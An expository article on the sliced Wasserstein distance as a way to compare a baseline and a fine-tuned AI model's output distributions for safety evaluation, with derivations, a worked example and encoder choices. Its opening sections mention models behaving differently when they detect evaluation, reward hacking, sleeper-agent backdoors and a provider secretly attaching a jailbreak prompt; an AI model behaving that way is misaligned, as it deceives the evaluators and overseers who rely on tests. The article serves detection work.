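# The sliced Wasserstein distance for comparing the outputs of AI models in safety evaluation

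## What is compared, and why a multivariate distance is hard to estimate

The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two sets of high-dimensional vectors are. To compute it, one projects both sets onto many lines, finds how far one set's points would have to move along each line to match the other's, and averages the results. According to Nguyen's survey *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), Julien Rabin, Gabriel Peyré, Julie Delon and Marc Bernot introduced it in computer graphics in 2011. When the distance is applied to an AI model, the vectors represent the model's outputs or the values it computes internally.

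Suppose a developer has 5,000 outputs from a baseline model that has passed its safety evaluations, and 5,000 from a candidate model, which is a fine-tuned version of the baseline (trained further on a narrower set of examples). The developer can score both sets for toxicity, refusals and dangerous advice. Each score detects a kind of change that somebody anticipated. The developer also wants to know whether behaviour has changed in a way that no single score covers.

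Richter, He and colleagues (2024) observed such changes in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They trained the open model Llama3-8B-Instruct on five clusters of ordinary language tasks and found that its answers became more toxic on average, which they could see because they were already measuring toxicity. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and perturbing sentences, was more toxic than even a version that others had tuned to refuse less.

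A regulator that has certified a model has a related problem, because it later needs to know whether the model behind a company's programming interface (API) is still the certified one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision), distillation into another model, and a new system prompt as possible changes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds a hostile case, in which the provider secretly attaches a jailbreaking prompt to users' queries. If the regulator only needs to know whether anything has changed, cheaper tools exist. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and test the average log-probabilities that the API returns, which is enough to detect one step of fine-tuning. A distance between sets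 of outputs is more useful when the regulator wants to know how much the model's behaviour has changed.

The third use compares behaviour under test with behaviour in deployment. A model that can tell it is under evaluation may act differently, which can invalidate the measurement (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier applied to a model's internal values could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined. However, an internal difference may not affect the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work that found a compliance gap (a difference in how often the model complies under the two conditions) above 1% in only five of 25 models. Evaluators therefore have reason to compare outputs as well as internal values, and to keep the two results separate.

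### From outputs to clouds of points

Given a source of prompts and fixed sampling settings, a model produces each possible output with some probability. These probabilities form its output distribution. The developer cannot observe this distribution directly and must infer it from a sample, here 5,000 draws.

Text also has to be converted to numbers before anyone can measure a distance. An embedding is a vector that a fixed model computes to represent an output. The widely used sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, turns each text into 384 numbers. An activation is a vector of internal values that the model under study computes at one layer and one token position, often with a thousand or more entries. Either way, the developer has two sets of 5,000 points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions and must measure how far apart the sets are.

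### The Wasserstein distance

If two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Gaspard Monge posed this problem in 1781 for moving actual earth.

A plan for the move is a coupling. Formally, a coupling of distributions P and Q is a joint distribution γ over pairs (x, y) in which the x values follow P and the y values follow Q, so that γ specifies how much mass travels from each x to each y. Every coupling has an average cost, and the distance takes the cheapest:

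W_p(P, Q) = ( inf over γ of E‖x − y‖^p )^(1/p)

Each move adds its length to a plan's total when p = 1 and its squared length when p = 2, so long moves count for more when p = 2. For two samples of equal size, there is always a one-to-one pairing of the baseline's outputs with the candidate's that gives the smallest possible total.

W_1 can detect a difference between two sets of outputs that have the same mean and variance. Suppose we place eight outputs from each model on a line. Four of the baseline's outputs are at −1 and four are at +1. The candidate has one at −2, six at 0 and one at +2. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To turn the first set into the second, we can move one output from −1 to −2, another from +1 to +2, and the other six to 0. Every move has length 1, so the average is 1. Another coupling moves one output from −1 to +2 and one from +1 to −2. Those two moves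 have length 3, which raises the average to 1.5. W_1 is the smallest average over all couplings, which here is 1.

*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with distributions that have the same means and variances but visibly different shapes. Some safety tools do rely on an average. The detector in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) computes the mean embedding of a model's safe responses and flags any new response whose angle to that mean is unusually wide. Two responses that differ from the mean in opposite directions can therefore receive the same score. A coupling specifies where each piece of mass moves, so it retains both the direction and the size of a change.

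### Why the estimate fails in high dimension

The formula uses the true distributions, but the developer has only samples from them. This hardly matters for an average, whose error shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of outputs, so quadrupling n halves the error. The error in estimating the Wasserstein distance in d dimensions in general shrinks only like n^(−1/d) when d is above 2.

The cause is the empty space between sampled points. Suppose n vectors are sampled from the uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A small cube around each sampled point, extending a distance r in both directions along every coordinate, has volume (2r)^d, so the small cubes together cover at most n(2r)^d of the space. This bound equals one half when r = ½(2n)^(−1/d). At least half of the distribution then lies farther than r from every sampled point, and any coupling of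 the distribution with the sample has to move that half at least a distance r.

With 5,000 points, r is 0.005 in two dimensions but 0.488 in 384, where even five million points only reduce it to 0.479. Halving r takes 2^d times as many outputs, which is about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions and about 4 × 10^115 times as many in 384. Real embeddings do not fill their space evenly, so the rate depends on the smaller number of dimensions they effectively occupy. If that number were 20, halving the error would still take about a million times as many outputs.

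The sample-based estimate is also biased, as Bischoff and colleagues note. Two samples from the same model share almost no points, so the estimated distance between them is positive even though the true distance is zero. This null level can be a large part of the measured distance. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports a mean Wasserstein distance of 1.02 across models between the distributions for genuine and hallucinated answers. After random shuffling of the labels, which removes any real difference, the mean was still 0.34. A developer can still test for a change by comparing the observed distance with distances computed after shuffling, but the raw value doesn't measure the size of the change.

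Computation is the smaller obstacle. An exact solution requires the distance between every possible pair, 25 million of them for two sets of 5,000, and then a search for the pairing with the smallest total distance. The standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, needs on the order of n³ steps, or roughly 10^11 here. A computer can do that once without trouble, but repeating it for a thousand shuffles is much more demanding, and at 50,000 outputs per model each run takes a thousand times as long. Slicing is fast because the best pairing on a line comes from sorting both sets and matching them in order. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, describe the sliced distance as the standard alternative in high dimensions, where the full distance is difficult to estimate reliably.

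### Three things that "tail" can mean

Safety evaluators worry most about the tail of a model's behaviour, and the word covers three different things.

The tail can be defined by frequency, as the set of rare outputs, such as one harmful answer in 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that at this rate 5,000 independent trials contain no harmful output 60.7% of the time. In those cases neither the sliced nor the full distance can detect the harmful behaviour. Rates of this order occur in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked what they call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the rate in deployment was 35.2. Even at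 the higher rate, 5,000 outputs would contain fewer than two cases on average.

It can also mean an extreme value along one direction, such as a toxicity score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 when most answers score below 0.1. A rare output need not be extreme. For example, polite, fluent instructions for making a poison may appear once in 10,000 answers and have a typical toxicity score.

Finally, there are joint extremes, where the danger comes from a combination of scores. Suppose 1,000 of the baseline's 5,000 outputs show high capability in a dangerous subject and another 1,000 show high willingness to help with harm, but no output shows both. The candidate has the same two totals, but 200 of its outputs show both. A chart of either score alone looks the same for the two models. Only a comparison of the two scores together can detect the change, and this is where a multivariate distance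 has the greatest advantage over separate scores.

### Use in safety work so far

Using the sliced Wasserstein distance to compare a baseline model with a candidate is a proposal, not an established practice in safety evaluation, and the closest published uses compare other things.

Kaur compared prompts to test whether two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people really ask, represented by 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur reports that the sliced Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD, which compares two distributions through averages of many nonlinear features) both confirm a gap that simpler similarity scores had shown. The reported distances support this only weakly, since those from benchmark to real queries run from 0.014 to 0.020 and those between the benchmarks run from 0.014 to 0.022. Kaur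 also does not say which of the two measures produced these figures or give a null level for them.

Wybitul and colleagues compared activations in research on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. They trained six small language models to separate biology from other subjects to varying degrees. Within each model, they compared final-layer activations for 1,024 biology texts with those for 1,024 other texts, using 512 random projections. The sliced distance, MMD and a third measure all showed biology further from the other subjects in models trained more strongly to separate them. This agreement is modest evidence that the sliced distance tracks a real change in activations, in this case one the experimenters produced deliberately.

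Other safety researchers use related methods. To monitor models that revise their own work, *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines changes in meaning, vocabulary, structure and the statistical distribution of outputs into a drift index. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) applies MMD to activations to predict deception by AI agents. Richter and colleagues report ordinary Wasserstein distances, but on toxicity scores, which are already one-dimensional.

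Developers tend to compare rates of behaviours they have named in advance. Williams and colleagues did so for 20 categories of misbehaviour at OpenAI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with deployment traffic by how often the model states that it is being tested. Such rates are easy to interpret but cover only the named behaviours.

The sliced distance is used regularly outside safety. *SOL* (2026) builds on it to evaluate text from language models, and *APEX* (2026) builds on it to evaluate generated images. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss* (2026) uses it as a training objective when compressing language models. The application closest to an evaluator's work is in online retail, where *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) used the distance to monitor a company's data for shifts. It detected 82.7% of strong shifts, but with a fixed, uncalibrated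 threshold it also raised false alarms about 10% of the time.

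## Building the distance from one-dimensional projections

The sliced Wasserstein distance owes its speed to the one-dimensional case, where sorting replaces the search over pairings.

### Matching two samples on a line

Suppose a developer has one number per output, such as a toxicity score, with n scores from the baseline model and n from the candidate. The cheapest pairing matches the lowest baseline score with the lowest candidate score, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. If x_(i) and y_(i) are the i-th smallest scores in the two samples, then

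W_p^p = (1/n) · Σ |x_(i) − y_(i)|^p

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n.

Nguyen proves this with a swapping argument. Take two baseline scores a < a′ and two candidate scores b < b′, and suppose that a pairing crosses them, so that a goes to b′ and a′ goes to b. For p = 2, the crossed pairs cost more than the uncrossed ones by

(a − b′)² + (a′ − b)² − (a − b)² − (a′ − b′)² = 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b)

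which is positive. Uncrossing them therefore lowers the total. Every pairing that is out of order contains a crossing, so repeated swaps lead to the sorted pairing, and none of them raises the cost. The argument works for any p above 1, because the two crossed differences have the same sum as the uncrossed ones but lie further apart, and raising to the power p penalises the spread. For p = 1 there can be ties. Moving 0 and 1 to 2 and 3 costs a total of 4 whether or not the paths cross. Sorting is still optimal in that case, but it is no longer the only optimal pairing.

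A more general formula covers any two distributions on a line. The quantile function F_P⁻¹(u) gives the value below which a fraction u of the distribution P lies, so that u = 0.5 gives the median. In terms of quantiles,

W_p(P, Q)^p = ∫ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)|^p du, for u from 0 to 1.

The formula compares the median of one distribution with the median of the other, the 99th percentile with the 99th percentile, and so on. For p = 1, the result is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions (Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues, 2022, *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*).

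The quantile formula also handles samples of different sizes. Suppose the baseline has the scores 0 and 3 and the candidate has 0, 1 and 5. The baseline's quantile function is 0 up to u = 1/2 and 3 above it. The candidate's is 0 up to u = 1/3, then 1 up to u = 2/3, then 5. The gap between the two functions is 0 for the first third of the range, 1 for the next sixth and 2 for the remaining half, so W_1 = 1/6 + 1 = 7/6. This amounts to splitting the mass at each baseline score into smaller pieces and moving each piece separately.

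### Slices and the Radon transform

A direction is a vector θ of length 1. Projecting a vector x onto it gives the number ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ_1x_1 + … + θ_dx_d. If θ points along one axis, this number is the corresponding coordinate of x. Any other direction gives a weighted combination of several coordinates.

The Radon transform, which Johann Radon introduced in 1917, describes what projection does to a probability density f. For a direction θ and a number t, it is the integral of the density over all the points that project to t:

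Rf(θ, t) = ∫ f(x) dx, over the x with ⟨θ, x⟩ = t.

These points form a line perpendicular to θ in two dimensions, and a hyperplane (a flat surface of dimension d − 1) in d dimensions. Medical CT scanners use the two-dimensional version. They measure how much an X-ray beam weakens to find the total density along its path, and a computer inverts the transform to produce an image of the body's interior.

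If we fix θ and let t vary, Rf(θ, t) is the density of the slice in direction θ. The probability that a projected point falls at or below t is the integral of f over the region where ⟨θ, x⟩ ≤ t. Integrating over that region one hyperplane at a time gives the integral of Rf(θ, s) over all s up to t. The density is the derivative of this probability with respect to t, which is Rf(θ, t).

For example, a uniform density on a square with sides of length 1 gives a flat slice when projected onto one of its sides, because every perpendicular line that crosses the square has length 1 inside it. It gives a triangular slice when projected onto a diagonal, with a peak of height √2, the length of the other diagonal.

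A sample of outputs has no density because all of its mass sits at separate points. *Sliced and Radon Wasserstein Barycenters of Measures* (Bonneel, Rabin and colleagues, 2015) extends the Radon transform to any distribution and shows that its value in direction θ is still the distribution of the projected points. For 5,000 embeddings, each slice is a list of 5,000 equally weighted numbers.

### Why the slices together determine the distribution

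Projecting onto a line discards information, because all the points on a hyperplane perpendicular to the line land on the same number. In the earlier example, the two models have equal totals for dangerous capability and for willingness to help with harm, but only the candidate has outputs (200 of 5,000) that show both. If we record each property as 1 or 0, every output sits at a corner of a square. The two models have identical slices along each axis, but their slices differ in the direction halfway between the axes, because an output with both properties projects to √2 and only the candidate has such outputs.

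The slices in all directions always reveal a difference if one exists. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which represents a distribution by its average against waves of every orientation and frequency:

φ_P(ξ) = E exp(−2πi⟨ξ, x⟩)

The direction of the vector ξ is the orientation of the wave, and its length is the frequency. Now take the frequencies along a single direction by setting ξ = sθ:

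φ_P(sθ) = E exp(−2πi s⟨θ, x⟩)

The right-hand side depends on x only through the projection ⟨θ, x⟩, so it is the one-dimensional Fourier transform of the slice in direction θ. The transform of a slice therefore equals the transform of the whole distribution along the line through the origin in direction θ, a result known as the Fourier slice theorem.

Each slice gives the Fourier transform φ_P along one line through the origin, and these lines together fill the whole space. The slices in all directions therefore determine φ_P everywhere. Since two distributions with the same Fourier transform are identical, the slices also determine the distribution, a result called the Cramér–Wold theorem.

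The Fourier transform also explains why the distance is called "sliced", because projecting the data amounts to slicing its Fourier transform. Bonnotte (2013), in *Unidimensional and Evolution Methods for Optimal Transportation*, remarks that "projected" would at first sight be a better word, because the method projects the data.

The theorem requires all directions. For any finite set of directions in two or more dimensions, two different distributions can have the same slice in every direction in the set, as the capability and willingness example shows for two directions. The number of slices needed in practice depends on the estimation error, which should be considered together with the choice of sample size.

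### The definition and where it came from

The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the p-th power of the one-dimensional distance over all directions and then takes the p-th root:

SW_p(P, Q) = ( E_θ W_p(P_θ, Q_θ)^p )^(1/p)

Here P_θ and Q_θ are the slices of P and Q in direction θ, and θ is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere.

Rabin, Peyré and colleagues named the distance in *Wasserstein Barycenter and its Application to Texture Mixing* (2011). They wanted to blend image textures by averaging clouds of points, and the full Wasserstein distance was too slow to compute for clouds as large as they needed. Bonnotte traces the idea to a 2006 algorithm by François Pitié, Anil Kokaram and Rozenn Dahyot, which transferred colours between pictures by matching their distributions along a few axes at a time. The result depended on the choice of axes, and Marc Bernot, who co-wrote the 2011 paper,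 proposed using all directions instead. Bonnotte then proved that SW_p is a distance in the mathematical sense and showed how it relates to W_p.

The 2011 definition by Rabin and colleagues uses a different scale because it sums over the points without dividing by n and integrates over the sphere without dividing by its area. For three points in the plane, their squared distance is 6π, or about 19, times the value that the formula above gives for p = 2. Bonneel and colleagues use the averaged form, which is now standard. Anyone comparing published values should check which convention they use.

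SW_p is zero only when the two distributions, P and Q, are equal. It is computed from an average of non-negative terms, one for each direction, so it can be zero only if the projections of P and Q match in every direction outside a set of probability zero. The Fourier transforms of P and Q are continuous, so they must match in the remaining directions too, and the Cramér–Wold theorem then gives P = Q. This result applies to the true distributions; finite samples drawn from the same distribution still give a positive distance on average.

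SW_p also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. If a developer updates a model ten times and each version is within 0.1 of the one before, the last version is within 1 of the first. This guarantee requires the p-th root. For example, if the first of three versions has all its outputs at 0 on a line, the second at 1 and the third at 2, then without the root the distance for p = 2 is 4 between the first and third versions, which is more than the sum of the two distances of 1 between neighbours.

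### The algorithm and its cost

No computer can average over infinitely many directions. The usual estimate draws L directions θ_1, …, θ_L at random and averages over those, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation:

estimate of SW_p^p = (1/L) · Σ W_p(P_θl, Q_θl)^p

where the sum runs over l from 1 to L. For two samples of n vectors with d entries each, the steps are:

1. Draw d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a direction θ and takes about d operations.
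2. Project every vector in both samples onto θ. This takes about n·d operations.
3. Sort the baseline's projections and the candidate's projections. This takes about n·log n operations.
4. Subtract one sorted list from the other entry by entry, raise the absolute differences to the power p, and average them. This takes about n operations.
5. Repeat the first four steps for L directions, average the L results, and take the p-th root.

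The first step produces a uniform direction because the density of d independent normal numbers depends only on the length of the vector they form. Numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 would not work, because they fill a cube, and directions towards its corners would be drawn more often.

Projection and sorting account for almost all of the computation, so the total is about L·n·(d + log n) operations, as Nguyen also finds. With 5,000 outputs per model and 384-dimensional embeddings, projecting takes about 30 times as many operations as sorting. A run with 1,000 slices needs about 2 × 10^9 operations, compared with roughly 10^11 for one exact solution by the Hungarian method. With 50,000 outputs per model, the two methods need about 2 × 10^10 and 10^14 operations, so the advantage of slicing grows quickly with the sample size. Slicing also uses less memory, because the computer can process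 one slice at a time and store two lists of n numbers instead of a table of n² distances.

### A worked example with three points

Let the baseline sample be A = {(0,0), (2,0), (0,2)} and the candidate sample be B = {(1,1), (3,1), (0,4)}. Four directions equally spaced over half the circle are enough to show the calculation. The other half is redundant because opposite directions give mirror-image projections, and so the same distance.

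| Direction | Projections of A, sorted | Projections of B, sorted | Squared W_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 2/3 |
| 45° | 0, √2, √2 | √2, 2√2, 2√2 | 2 |
| 90° | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |
| 135° | −√2, 0, √2 | −√2, 0, 2√2 | 2/3 |

At 0°, for instance, the projections are the horizontal coordinates. The sorted lists differ by 0, 1 and 1, so the mean squared difference is 2/3. Its average over the four directions is 4/3.

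To compute the full distance, we compare all six ways of pairing the three points of A with the three points of B and choose the one with the smallest average squared distance. That pairing sends (0,0) to (1,1), (2,0) to (3,1) and (0,2) to (0,4). The squared distances are 2, 2 and 4, so the squared W_2 is their average, 8/3, which is twice the average over the four slices.

The average over all directions is slightly lower, at 1.326. The pairing with the smallest squared distance in the plane also has the smallest squared distance on each of the four lines in the table, but not on lines between 0° and about 18°. At 10°, sorting pairs (0,0) with (0,4) and (0,2) with (1,1), which gives a squared distance of 0.83, while the best pairing in the plane would give 0.93.

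Each line can have its own best pairing, so the sliced distance does not produce a single plan for moving the baseline's outputs to the candidate's. An evaluator who wants to know which outputs account for the change needs an additional method.

### The sliced distance is at most W_2/√d

The factor of two in the example is the number of dimensions. In general,

SW_2² ≤ W_2²/d

To prove this, take the best coupling of P and Q in the full space, and let (x, y) be a pair drawn from it. Projecting both members of every pair onto θ gives a coupling of the two slices. It may not be the best coupling on that line, so

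W_2(P_θ, Q_θ)² ≤ E⟨θ, x − y⟩²

We now average over θ. For a fixed difference z = x − y, we can rotate the axes so that z lies along the first one, which gives ⟨θ, z⟩² = ‖z‖²·θ_1². The squared entries of θ sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average of θ_1² is 1/d. The right-hand side therefore averages to E‖x − y‖²/d, which is W_2²/d. Bonnotte proves the corresponding bound for every p, with the average of |θ_1|^p in place of 1/d.

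The two sides are equal when the candidate's distribution is the baseline's distribution moved by a fixed vector m. Every quantile of the slice in direction θ then moves by ⟨θ, m⟩, so the squared distance on that line is ⟨θ, m⟩², and its average over directions is ‖m‖²/d. The full squared distance is ‖m‖². Moving every point by m gives this value, and no coupling gives a smaller one, because the mean squared length of the moves is never less than the squared length of the average move, which is m for every coupling.

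*Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections* (2021) shows more generally that, for any two distributions, SW_2² equals the squared distance between the means divided by d, plus the SW_2² that remains after centring both distributions at zero. In the three-point example, the means differ by (2/3, 4/3), so the first term is 10/9, or about 84% of the total of 1.326. The rest reflects a change of shape. An evaluator could use the same split to check whether a large value reflects anything beyond a change in the average embedding, which is much easier to measure directly.

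When the shape changes, SW_2² can fall well below the bound. In the capability and willingness example, the optimal plan adds a property to 200 outputs and removes one from another 200. Each move has length 1, so W_2² = 400/5,000 = 0.08. The bound is then 0.04, but SW_2² is about 0.0145. On almost every line, sorting pairs the projected outputs more closely than the optimal plan in the plane does, and along the two axes the distance is zero. A shift of the mean with the same W_2 would give an SW_2² nearly three times as large.

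Bischoff and colleagues note that the sliced distance (SW) does not converge to the full Wasserstein distance (W) even with unlimited samples and slices. Upper bounds on W in terms of SW exist for distributions confined to a bounded region, but the two that *Sharp comparisons between sliced and standard 1-Wasserstein distances* (2025) quotes both weaken as the dimension grows.

### Why raw values shrink with dimension

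Suppose an update moves every output's embedding by a distance of 1 in the same direction. W_2 is then 1 regardless of the number of dimensions d, while SW_2 is 1/√d, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.051 in 384 and 0.016 in 4,096. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the change, so only a small part of the change appears in a typical slice.

Using p = 1 does not avoid the problem. Noroozi (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, derives both distances for shifted distributions and finds that their ratio depends on d through the Gamma function. The ratio is the average of |θ_1|, which is

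Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d + 1)/2))

or about 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.041 in 384. For large d it is close to √(2/(πd)), so it also falls like 1/√d.

Raw values from encoders with different numbers of dimensions are therefore not comparable. The value changes even if the extra dimensions contain only zeros. Appending 382 zeros to every point in the three-point example leaves W_2² at 8/3 but reduces SW_2² from 1.326 to 0.0069.

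Multiplying SW_2² by d removes this effect. The product equals W_2² for a pure shift, never exceeds W_2², and stays the same when zeros are appended. A program can also introduce the factor by accident if it omits the division by length in the first step of the algorithm. It then uses vectors whose squared length averages d, which multiplies the expected SW_2² by d. An evaluator should therefore report the dimension and state whether the directions have length 1.

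Tran, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices*, study a related correction for data that lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. Only the part of a random direction that lies inside the subspace affects the slice. The squared length of that part averages k/d, so SW_2² in the full space is k/d times its value within the subspace. They conclude that one constant factor can correct for all the uninformative slices at once. They focus on training models, where adjusting the learning rate has the same effect as the constant. An evaluator has no learning rate to adjust and would have to estimate k, which is difficult because real embeddings only approximately fit a subspace.

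Any such constant only changes the units. It multiplies the null level and the observed distance by the same amount, so the result of a permutation test stays the same. It also doesn't restore what the averaging removed. For the joint change in capability and willingness, multiplying SW_2² by d gives 0.029, while the full squared distance is 0.08.

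## Turning outputs and activations into vectors

The distance compares vectors, so it can only detect differences that appear in the vectors. If an encoder gives the same vector to a safe answer and a dangerous one, neither the sliced nor the full Wasserstein distance can distinguish them. Before computing the distance, an evaluator therefore has to decide which differences between outputs matter.

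### Vectors of behaviour scores

The simplest vector is a list of scores. A developer might rate each answer from 0 to 1 for toxicity, refusal and dangerous technical detail, which gives three coordinates. Any difference is easy to interpret, and the vectors preserve which scores occur together, which separate charts of each score would not show. With three coordinates the full Wasserstein distance is also practical, because its error shrinks like n^(−1/3) as the sample size n grows, so there is little reason to slice. However, the scores leave out every behaviour that nobody thought to rate.

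A score computed from the answer alone also leaves out the prompt. Suppose half the prompts are harmful. The baseline model refuses those and answers the rest, while the candidate model does the opposite. Each model refuses half the time, so the distance between their distributions of refusal scores is zero. Adding the prompt's harmfulness as another coordinate solves this, because the two models' points then lie at different corners of a square. An evaluator who works with text embeddings can embed the prompt and answer together, or compare one category of prompts at a time.

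### One vector per text

An encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 needs no list of behaviours. Developers train such encoders to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the vectors discard much of the wording. This helps when two models phrase the same advice differently, but it can hide a small change with serious consequences, such as a dose ten times too high.

*SOL* measured how much a small change to texts affects the distance with different encoders. It compared 5,000 web documents with 5,000 others in which 1% of the words had been shuffled. With hidden states from GPT-2 Large, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the squared distance was 46% higher than for unaltered texts. With the encoders GTE, E5 and BGE, which their developers trained mainly for semantic similarity and search, it was only 2% to 6% higher.

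A language model such as GPT-2 can serve as an encoder because it computes a hidden state, which is a vector of activations, at every token. The number of states varies with the length of the text, so the evaluator has to convert them into a form that can be compared across texts. A common choice is to keep only the last state. GPT-2 is a causal model, meaning each state depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole text.

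In practice, the last state mostly reflects the end of the text. *SOL* replaced ten tokens with random ones in texts of up to 256 tokens and computed the ordinary sliced distance, scaled for dimension, between GPT-2 Large's last states. The distance was 0.97 for unaltered texts, 2.55 when the replaced tokens were at the beginning, 3.75 when they were in the middle and 23.92 when they were at the end. An evaluator who used last states to compare two chatbots might therefore mainly measure whether their answers end with a disclaimer or stop at the length limit.

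Averaging the states over all tokens includes every position but dilutes brief content. If 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer contain dangerous instructions, shifting those 20 states by some amount shifts the mean by only 2% of that amount. Splitting long answers into passages and embedding each separately reduces this dilution, although passages from the same answer are not independent samples.

The mean also discards how the states spread around it. Two states at −1 and +1 on a line have the same mean as two states at 0. This loss matters less because each state depends on its context, so reordering a text changes the states and usually their mean too. When *SOL* permuted the sentences in a set of documents, the sliced distance between mean vectors rose to 2.1 times its value for unaltered texts, compared with 2.6 times for a distance that uses every state. The distance between mean vectors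 rose slightly more when it duplicated and deleted passages.

### Double slicing

The distance that *SOL* proposes, also called SOL, keeps every token's state. Each text becomes a cloud of points, and each model's output becomes a collection of clouds. Comparing two collections directly would require a Wasserstein distance between every pair of clouds and then an optimal pairing of the texts. With 5,000 texts from each model, that means 25 million small transport problems before the main one can start. SOL avoids them by slicing twice:

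1. Run each text through a fixed encoder and collect the state at every token.
2. Draw a random direction ξ, project all the states onto it, and sort the projections within each text. This gives a quantile function Q(u) for each text, with u running from 0 to 1 regardless of the text's length.
3. Draw a random function g(u), multiply Q(u) by it, and integrate from 0 to 1. Each text is now a single number.
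4. Sort the numbers for the two sets of texts, match them in order, and average the squared differences.
5. Repeat for many pairs of ξ and g, average the results, multiply by the number of dimensions d, and take the square root.

In symbols, if z(x) = ∫ Q_(ξ,x)(u) g(u) du is the number for text x, then

SOL² = d · E_(ξ,g) W_2²(z of the first set, z of the second set).

The factor d removes the shrinkage with dimension described earlier.

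The second slice captures information about the cloud's shape that the mean discards. For the two states at −1 and +1, the quantile function is −1 on the first half of the interval and +1 on the second. For two states at 0, it is zero everywhere. If g is constant, both texts get 0, because a constant g returns a multiple of the projected mean. If g is −1 on the first half and +1 on the second, the first text gets 1 and the second gets 0. SOL draws g from a Gaussian process, which produces smooth random curves, so for almost every draw the result depends on the cloud's shape as well as its mean.

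However, SOL doesn't remove the dilution of brief passages. Those 20 dangerous tokens make up only 2% of the cloud, so they get only 2% of the weight in the integral.

*SOL* proves that the exact distance between two finite collections of equally weighted texts is zero only if the collections are identical. The proof assumes that the encoder is injective, meaning that no two different texts have the same last hidden state. If two texts x and y produce the same cloud, they must have the same length, because each state in a text comes from a different opening stretch of it and injectivity makes those states distinct. The last state of x also appears in y's cloud at some position j, so by injectivity x is identical to the first j tokens of y. Since x and y have the same length, j is the final position, and the texts are identical. Moritz Piening and Robert Beinert had already shown that double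 slicing distinguishes any two different finite collections of clouds, provided that the random functions g can come arbitrarily close to any function.

The assumption is reasonable for causal models. Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under certain conditions, these models are almost surely injective, meaning that they give different texts different vectors. They also found no collisions in large collections of prompts. But the proof does not apply to Dream, the encoder that *SOL* recommends, because Dream is bidirectional and each of its states depends on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The guarantee also covers only the part of each text that the encoder reads, up to 1,024 tokens in the main experiments, and only the exact distance, not an estimate from finitely many slices. Most importantly for safety, injectivity does not ensure that the vectors of different texts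 are far apart. The vectors for "safe to mix" and "not safe to mix" could be closer together than those for two harmless paraphrases.

### SOL compared with generative perplexity and MAUVE

SOL was motivated by diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Researchers usually cannot compute the exact probability that such a model assigns to a text, so they often report generative perplexity instead. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a fixed reference model assigns to the generated text. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the reference model.

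If we ignore the adjustment for length, the quantity inside the exponential is

H(p_gen) + KL(p_gen ‖ p_ref)

where H is the entropy of the generated texts, a measure of their variety, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their distribution from the reference model's. A model can therefore improve its score just by producing less varied text. Researchers try to guard against this by also reporting token entropy, but that measures the variety of tokens within each text, so it doesn't register when all the texts are the same.

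*SOL* demonstrated the problem with two sets of 3,000 web texts. One set stayed fixed as the reference, while copies of a single text replaced more and more of the other. This simulated extreme mode collapse, in which a model loses most of its variety. Token entropy stayed within 0.001 of 5.437 and generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, but SOL rose sharply. A safety evaluator who averages a toxicity score over outputs would also miss this collapse, because a model that repeats one answer of average toxicity would pass.

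The experiment is strong evidence for comparing distributions but weaker evidence for double slicing, because most distances between distributions would detect such an extreme change. In a subtler test, *SOL* started with an even mixture of world news and sports articles and gradually removed the sports or added business and science. SOL rose at every step, whether topics were removed or added. The ordinary sliced distance between mean vectors did almost as well. Its rank correlations with the size of the change were 1.000 and 0.9995.

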